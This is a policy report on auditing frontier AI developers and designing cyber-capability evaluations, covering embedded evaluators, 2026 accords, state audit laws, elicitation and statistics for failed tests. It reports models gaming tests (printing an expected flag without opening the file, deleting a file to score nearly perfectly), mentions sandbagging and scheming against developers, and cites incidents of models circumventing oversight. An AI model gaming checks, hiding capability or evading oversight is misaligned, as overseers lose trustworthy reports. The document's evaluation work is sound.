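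A developer's own rules may not cover all internal use of its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI followed that document would examine internal use only in those cases.

The investigation after the attack shows how hard it is to catch up later. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site and later returned, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI,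 so its tone deserves some caution, but the investigators admitted this weakness themselves. California has also sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Some evaluators worry about offending the developers they depend on. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, says they have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* compares her concern to the history of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank,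 proposes paying evaluators from a shared fund that companies and governments contribute to. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so even an unpaid evaluator is under pressure not to lose access. Only a right of access that the developer can't withdraw would remove that pressure, and such a right probably requires a law or a long contract.

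Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would set waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

The scope of an audit matters as much as its funding. The Frontier Model Forum holds that developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Developers know where testing is likely to be informative, but they also know where the results are likely to embarrass them, and this arrangement lets them keep auditors away from those areas. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope when they find something worth investigating. Desai (2026), in *Schellman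 CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The warning is correct, although her firm sells AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements.

An otherwise independent audit can lose its independence if the developer controls what is published. METR opened its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a notice that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. The notice lets readers give the report less weight, but they can't know what it would have contained if OpenAI's approval had not been required.

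Some critics think working inside a company threatens an auditor's independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors need people more than documents, and it is hard to get to know staff from a distance. Bank supervision suggests a compromise. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate. His firm works in AI security, so he too has an interest in larger audits.

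### The agreements of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access comparable to that of each company's own risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On September 29, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

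In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". This is an audit of safeguards and procedures, and an outsider could complete it without testing whether a model can attack a network.

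The accord also leaves most questions about auditors, access and assurance to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and Desai adds that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. The signatories say they will meet to set standards and that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. A federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on October 4, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

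Anthropic described its own arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted content.

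Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The phrase "independent evaluator of Anthropic" can therefore describe two very different arrangements, and readers have to find out which one applies.

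METR's position is well above AAL-1, and its access to people and internal systems resembles AAL-2. It falls short of AAL-3, which gives auditors authority to examine anything and requires someone other than the developer to pay for the work. Krell thinks six people can't audit a frontier laboratory at all and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The experience of the Hugging Face investigators suggests he is at least partly right.

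OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending a team of six for four months. It will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
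- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor training and correct faults. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

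Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The right is valuable because it allows readers to see what the evidence doesn't cover, even though the gaps remain.

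Many researchers replied that this was far less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. It also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

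The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The agreements therefore leave out a central part of a governance audit. They also focus on alignment and safeguards, so they would not settle a claim like Developer A's. OpenAI has arranged outside capability tests separately. For GPT-5, for example, it lists offensive cybersecurity among the areas that external teams assessed.

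A dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, made the limits on conversations with staff more contentious. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers say that the new agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and that the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw external auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all.

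Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break its rules with good intentions. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders are likely to say less to the next auditor, especially if the company also decides whom the auditor may meet. Auditors need private interviews with employees, which METR proposed in October, and employees need a written rule about what they may tell auditors.

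### What state laws require

State legislators have begun to answer some of these questions. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this division of responsibility in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that rules written too early might entrench bad policy. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

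Illinois went further in 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for catastrophic risks, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. This summary comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and offered input on the wording of the Illinois bill.

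California's two 2026 laws regulate auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ the evaluators. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful companies and define an adequate audit. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study of how the state could license auditors, though the study may lead to a bill in early 2027.

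These laws don't work well together for now because they apply in different states. Illinois requires the audit, while California is working out who may perform one and how. Registration will be little evidence of an auditor's quality until the standards exist. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan fears the opposite case, in which a company volunteers for tests to reassure the public but doesn't want to find anything. Her worry seems more serious for severe risks, since even in a minimal compulsory audit, the auditor's presence doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

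### Auditing against a policy the developer can rewrite

A developer that wrote its own safety policy can also change it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links stronger safeguards to more capable models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

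One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals continue. Policies also have to change as people learn more. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it will update the document as its processes and legal duties change, and Illinois now requires an annual update. But an audit of compliance can't show whether a revision was good or merely convenient. The same decision to continue training could breach the old version of a policy and comply with the new one.

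Suppose Developer A's policy requires stronger safeguards before release if the model can complete a network attack without expert help. In testing, the model succeeds twice in 50 attempts. Developer A then changes "can complete" to "can reliably complete" and releases the model a week later. An auditor who arrives the following month and reads only the current policy will find that the company complied.

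Auditors can guard against this by recording which version of the policy was in force at the time of each company decision and judging the decision against that version. They should list every commitment the company has weakened since the last audit, with the date of the change and the test results the company had at the time. They also need a criterion that the developer didn't write. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practice alongside the company's policy, and California's working groups may eventually supply a standard. Until they do, Developer A's auditors should agree before the first test on what result would count as a completed attack, and publish that definition with their findings.

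## Designing a capability evaluation and drawing out what the model can do

Testers make several decisions before a capability evaluation, including what counts as a completed attack. They first work out who could cause which harm and which abilities that person would need from the model. They then choose safe tasks that require the same abilities and decide what result would count as dangerous. After that, they choose a version of the model, try to get its best performance, and record how they did it. Testers who instead start from a convenient set of tasks may get a precise score that nobody can connect to a real threat.

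### From a threat to a task

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the early steps with a cybersecurity example. An official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one state, so if the state has no nuclear plants, the testers need no nuclear scenario. The official is also worried only about insiders, developers who already work for an infrastructure operator. They can program and know the network, so help with either would add little. They would need help to move from one machine to the next inside the network while still being able to run harmful code, so the testers should measure this ability.

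A narrow description like this keeps the test manageable, but the result doesn't apply to outsiders. A broad description covers more attackers and leaves less time for each. Gekker and colleagues think it is often impossible to list every threat in advance, and suggest refining a first list over time. A description is too vague if it doesn't rule out any task. It is more worrying if a security expert can name a likely attacker that none of the tasks cover. Even a careful list will have gaps. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. A model has learned from far more varied material than any human has, so it could find a route that no expert considered.

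Testers can't examine every ability an attacker might use, so Gekker and colleagues give priority to abilities whose absence currently stops attackers, that cover the hardest part of the work, or that would let one attacker operate on a much larger scale. Testing abilities one at a time takes little effort and shows where the model gets stuck. Testing the whole sequence shows whether the model can connect the steps, but if it fails at step two, testers don't learn whether it could do step five. Most evaluations need both kinds of test, and if the results conflict, testers should find out why before they trust either. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with partial skill at several steps may learn the rest during the task from the material available to it. Mixed results on the separate abilities are therefore weak evidence that the model can't complete the whole sequence.

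A proxy task stands in for the harmful act. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the model has to find a hidden piece of text (the "flag") by solving a security problem. Such a task is hard to make both realistic and controlled, because a model with internet access may look up a published solution, while a model without it lacks something that nearly every real attacker has.

Existing tasks take less work to set up than new ones, but the model may have seen them in training. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote a command and its expected output, including the correct flag, and passed without opening the file. In another case, a model asked to reproduce a file's contents deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score. Both count as successes in the results, and testers notice the problem only by reading the logs. Some tasks also have little to do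 with the threat. Several groups have tested models on CSAW, a well-known security competition, but some of its puzzles mostly require general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze.

### Four kinds of test

| | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge, cheaply enough to compare many models | Whether the model can act on the knowledge, and whether it guessed |
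| Agent tasks | Whether the model can carry out a series of actions with tools and no human help | What a person and the model could do together; often also defenders who respond |
| Expert red teaming | Weaknesses that specialists find by following up surprising results | Whatever the specialists had no time or idea to try; the results are hard to repeat |
| Trials with human participants | How much further people get with the model than without it | What the model can do alone, and the persistence of real criminals |

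Question sets are a reasonable first screen. WMDP, one of the best known, contains multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. Gekker and colleagues object that such questions reward lucky guesses and give no credit to a model that works out 90% of a process but gets the last step wrong.

Agent tasks come closest to testing Developer A's claim, which is about finishing an attack, but scoring is their weak point. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of practice networks for testing models, uses a design that reduces false positives but may undercount partial progress or valid routes its designers didn't foresee. One remedy is to score milestones. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides a practice network called The Last Ones into 32 steps. An all-or-nothing score makes sense if the worry is a model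 that acts alone, but milestones matter more if the worry is a model that helps a criminal, who may be able to do the missing steps.

Red teams have less time than real attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says that Google DeepMind compensates by giving its red teams advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The paper also recommends keeping red teams separate from the staff who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

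Trials with human participants, called uplift studies, are the most direct way to test whether a model helps a novice get further. Meta included one in its test suite *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). But volunteers have less reason to persist than criminals do, and a trial can take so long that the developer releases a newer model before it ends.

### Setting the threshold before the test

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Shah and colleagues map each threshold to a measurable score. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are easy to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough that experts will agree on whether a model has crossed them. In their example, a system crosses the threshold if it can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time, which is enough for an attacker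 who can keep trying.

Testers can judge a model's capabilities against a fixed threshold or against what attackers can already do without the model. The second method avoids counting help that people could get from a search engine. However, its baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a better model, so after a few releases a developer could describe a very dangerous model as adding little risk. A fixed threshold is safer for severe harms because new releases don't change it.

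Testers should fix the threshold before they see any scores. If experts still disagree about what it means after seeing the results, the testers didn't define it clearly enough. The tasks also have to be harder than the threshold requires. In May 2026, AISI reported that two new models had near-100% success on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, which left little room to measure greater capability.

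### The model with and without its safeguards

Testers can examine the model as it will be released, which is what most attackers will face, or a helpful-only copy, which shows roughly what attackers would have if they got past the safeguards. Testers need the helpful-only copy to support claims about what the model can do, but a release decision should take both results into account.

A model that refuses harmful requests can appear less capable than it is. For *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, put 39 dangerous chemistry questions to several models. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with about half and its o1 with 10 to 15%, yet both scored 70 to 75% on knowledge of the subject. A tester who had only counted harmful answers might have concluded that o1 knew far less chemistry, when it mainly refused more often.

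A developer should respond differently to inability and refusal. If a model has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses to use it, the developer may be able to offer it through an API, provided it protects the weights from theft and is careful about letting customers train the model further. If a model lacks the ability but agrees to every request, it may be safe to release, but the developer needs to improve the safeguards before releasing a more capable successor. A single score that combines ability and refusal doesn't show which case applies.

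Developers can be imprecise about which model versions they test. According to FAR.AI researchers, Anthropic used a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused, and Meta's models "without guardrails" in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* still refused some requests. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from failures, and if a supposedly helpful-only copy keeps refusing, they have the wrong version.

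Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so someone may have to make a helpful-only copy through additional training, which could damage the model's abilities. When the FAR.AI researchers made helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama 3, the models refused much less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. This evidence is encouraging but limited, so auditors should compare the copy with the product on harmless tasks similar to those in the evaluation. If the copy does worse on them, auditors can learn little about the product from the copy's failures.

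Results also depend on how recent the tested version is. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's practice networks. Auditors who tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the later one.

### How 5% became 100%

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers usually fall short of this, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they got and what someone else could get. Nobody can measure this gap in advance, since that would require knowing the best possible method, but later testers sometimes show how large it was.

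In the best-known case, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) reported how several leading models performed on a new set of security tests. Some of the tasks involved buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of these flaws. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, presented a system called Naptime. With it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

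Glazunov and Brand wanted a model to work as systematically as a human security researcher. According to Cloud Wars, a technology news site, their system included a code browser, a debugger and Python. It also gave the model room to reason, let it interact with the program, checked its answers reliably, and sampled several solutions. Because all of this changed together, nobody can attribute the rise from 5% to 71% to the tools alone. The rise from 71% to 100% came from more attempts.

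This case involves one type of flaw and a long-outdated model, so the size of the jump can't be used to predict gains on other tests. It does show that the original 5% was far below what the model could do. Anyone who had relied on that figure as an upper bound would have been proved wrong within months, without any change to the model.

### Prompts and tools

Current models reason at length and use tools without much preparation, so an evaluation today is less likely to miss this much capability for the same reasons. Barnett and Thiergart expected that elicitation might become easier in this way, but called this very uncertain.

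Testers should try several prompts. Gekker and colleagues note that the style of a piece of code, or an irrelevant detail in the task, can noticeably change how often a model succeeds. Using the same prompt for every model makes them easier to compare, but tailoring the prompt to each model gives a better estimate of its best performance. If a model misreads the task, gives up early or submits its answer in the wrong format, the problem is probably the prompt.

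Faults in the tools are harder to spot, because a debugger crash or a time limit that cuts off a slow command can look like inability. Testers can catch such faults by having a human expert solve the task with the same tools. They also have to choose between general software, which others can reproduce, and software built for the task. To claim that a model can't do something, they should build software for the task, because a determined attacker would. A model working for many hours will also run out of room for the record of its work. AISI's testers deal with this by replacing earlier parts of the record with a summary that the model writes.

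### Attempts and feedback

In a study for AISI, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated attempts affect a model's success rate. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, using the same surrounding software for each model. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and in half of the runs the testers told it how each answer had scored. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first answer alone, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without.

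Whether to give the model feedback depends on the attacker. Someone who breaks into a network learns quickly whether a step worked, so feedback is realistic in that test. It is less realistic when the model gives advice that a user can't easily check. Scoring raises the same issue. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark in particular, models reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

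Testers can spend a fixed budget on one long run or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten runs, average success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse than in a single long run. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so small differences mean little. But the general pattern is plausible, because dividing the budget doesn't help if no run is long enough to finish the task. For a network attack, testers should first make each run long enough for a complete attack, and then add more runs.

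### The computing budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may read and write. A low limit makes tests affordable and imitates an attacker with little money, while a high limit shows what a patient or wealthy attacker could achieve.

Until late 2025, the choice of token budget made little difference in cyber tests, because many models got stuck early and wasted any extra budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, showed that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved at 50 million tokens but not at 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

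The effect is largest on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from the same year, estimates the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. That length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take a human longer also require more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A multi-step network attack is a long task, so a tight budget makes Developer A's claim look better supported than it is.

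The token budget can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold, so a threshold is incomplete unless it specifies the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 10%, the model would be below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

More computing doesn't help much on some tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues allowed over 600 times the usual computing budget and gained 0.3 points. In software engineering, exceeding the largest commonly used budgets added at most 1.3 percentage points. The researchers ran the models with only one simple set of supporting software, so they treat their results as a conservative lower bound.

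To judge whether a budget was large enough, testers can plot the share of successful runs against the number of tokens used and look at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope there:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here B is the token limit, and y is the percentage of runs that had succeeded by that point. g is the number of percentage points the model would gain if the budget increased tenfold and the curve continued at the same rate. Suppose 40% of runs succeed within 25 million tokens and 43% within 50 million. Then g is 3 divided by 0.301, or about 10 points, so the testers stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues consider growth weak when g is below 1. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still above 1 at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence that the budget was sufficient, but it can also result from a time limit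 or poor software.

Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, and also when most of the budget goes to hopeless runs. The lowest value between these extremes indicates what an attack would cost a criminal who spends as little as possible, which helps estimate how many people could afford one. But testing only up to the budget that gives this value is weak support for a developer's claim that an attack is impossible, because a hostile state could easily pay ten times the lowest cost.

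### Further training

Testers can also train the model on examples of the task. One objection is that this may teach the model something new, which someone with ordinary API access would never get. But it also gives testers an advantage, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test for misuse works only if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state with specialists and a large budget.

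Whether testers should train the model further before evaluating it depends on what access attackers could have. If attackers can only send text to the model, testing a specially trained version adds a safety margin. If the developer publishes the weights or sells further training as a service, or if the weights might be stolen, attackers could do the same training, so testers who skip it omit a realistic case. The training has gone wrong if the model memorises the practice tasks and does no better on new ones.

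Further training may also counteract sandbagging, but it needs examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can train a model on known types of software flaw, but not on undiscovered ones.

### What a report has to disclose

When a model fails a test, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed, but academic papers often leave this out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation. Among those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Yet the conclusions in about half of the abstracts were about "AI" in general.

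Many papers also tested outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model each paper tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points and grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers didn't give a test date and the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and whose models had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, but the estimated dates could also have inflated the larger figure. The researchers didn't repeat any of the tests, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change with a newer model. The missing settings are a more serious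 problem for auditors, because an old result is still informative about an old model if the paper describes the test properly.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which covers matters such as the exact model version, the test date, the reasoning mode and the tools. AISI's researchers want testers to state every limit on tokens, turns, time and cost, and to publish results as a curve over the budget. For an audit of a hazardous capability, the report should also contain:

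- the threat and the threshold, with the date on which the testers fixed them
- results with and without safeguards, and the number of refusals in each
- the number of runs, the feedback the model received and the rule for counting a success
- any help from humans during a run
- runs that failed because of a technical fault
- the methods of elicitation the testers tried, and those they left out for lack of time or access

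Some of these details could help an attacker. The FAR.AI researchers suggest that developers at least state publicly which thresholds a model crossed and give the full methods and results to a trusted government institute. That protects dangerous information, but deployers still need to know which tools and permissions the testers gave the model. Developers can share this without describing any attacks.

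### An evaluation for Developer A

In the invented example, the auditors could test Developer A's claim as follows.

| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Threat | A person with ordinary IT skills and no security training who uses the API; as a separate case, Deployer B's agent acting harmfully inside a hospital network |
| Abilities | Entering a first machine, gaining wider permissions, reaching the machines that hold patient records, and connecting these steps |
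| Tasks | Ten newly built practice networks with fictional records and no outside connection; a saved copy of public technical documents to replace the internet; short tasks for each ability |
| Threshold | One verified attack from start to finish, on any of the networks, within the agreed budget and without expert help |
| Version | A helpful-only copy of the model that Developer A plans to release, and the finished product |
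| Elicitation | Several prompts and standard security tools; 20 runs per network with up to 50 million tokens each, and more if the curve is still rising; further training on separate practice networks |
| Record | All settings, complete logs, milestones, refusals and technical faults |

The auditors would have to define "without expert help", because they are experts and they build the tools. A sensible rule is that they may prepare general tools in advance, since an attacker could download similar ones, but may not give hints about a particular network once a run has started. They should repeat the runs with the permissions of Deployer B's agent and report those results separately.

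Developer A says its model "cannot" do this, so a single success is enough to refute the claim. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if at least two runs solve it, which excludes lucky results. That rule is sensible for comparing generations of models, but a lucky attack would harm a hospital just as much as one the model could repeat. The auditors would still have to read the log of any success to rule out a fault in the test.

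At AISI's average of $10 a run, computing for the 200 runs on ten networks would cost about $2,000 for each version of the model, although long attacks would probably cost more than AISI's narrower tasks. Most of the money would go to the people who build the networks, improve the tools and read the logs. If the budget is tight, the auditors should cut the number of networks before they cut the effort on elicitation, because a poor setup would introduce the same error on every network.

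These runs test the model alone, so the auditors should add a small trial in which IT staff without security training attempt the short tasks, half of them with the model and half without. They could also repeat some failed runs and give the model a one-sentence hint from an expert at the point where it got stuck. If the model then succeeds, Deployer B should know that before it hands over the passwords, even though the success wouldn't refute Developer A's claim.

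## What a failed test says in numbers

A single success in the auditors' test would refute Developer A's claim that its model cannot complete a network attack. If every run fails, the auditors still have to estimate how often the model might succeed, because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts will usually fail all of ten runs. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the success rate, but it depends on assumptions that often don't hold in tests of language models.

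### The limit after no successes

Suppose the model succeeds in any one run with probability p, and the runs are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. One run fails with probability 1 − p, and n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long series of failures would be a strange coincidence. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that gives this coincidence a probability below 5%. The largest value they can't reject solves the equation

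(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, it is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Runs, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

If Developer A's auditors stop after ten failures, their result is compatible with a model that completes the attack a quarter of the time. After 300 failures, the highest compatible success rate falls to about 1%. Both figures assume that every run has the same chance of success, that the runs are independent, and that the scoring software detects every success.

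The 95% confidence describes the method. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than 5%. The probability that the model lacks the ability also depends on what the auditors had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Auditors who want more confidence can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller number. At 99% confidence, ten failures leave a limit of 37%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early medical trials, recommends keeping the choice of confidence level open, whereas the rule of three fixes it at 95%.

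Drug regulators rely on the same rule when a feared side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug safety staff, warns that the resulting limit can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Audits have the same problem, because a model that can't attack a network still gets a limit of 26% after ten failed runs. Auditors should never quote the limit as an estimate of the success rate.

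### An attacker can try again

Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. This again assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and also that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. These assumptions fit a criminal who tries 100 poorly guarded hospitals better than one who attacks the same hospital 100 times, since its staff would probably notice and lock the intruder out.

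If the model's true success rate is exactly at the zero-success limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because that is how the formula defines the limit. Auditors who want to protect against persistent attackers therefore have to run far more tests than the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make. For an attacker with 100 attempts to have at most a 5% chance of success, the success rate per attempt must be about 0.05% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,840 failures in a row. At the average of $10 a run that AISI paid in its cyber tests, the computing would cost about $58,000, which a developer can easily afford, but making the runs independent is harder.

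### Many runs of a few tasks

Testers usually run a small number of tasks many times each, and repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so on many tasks the last five runs added little information to the first.

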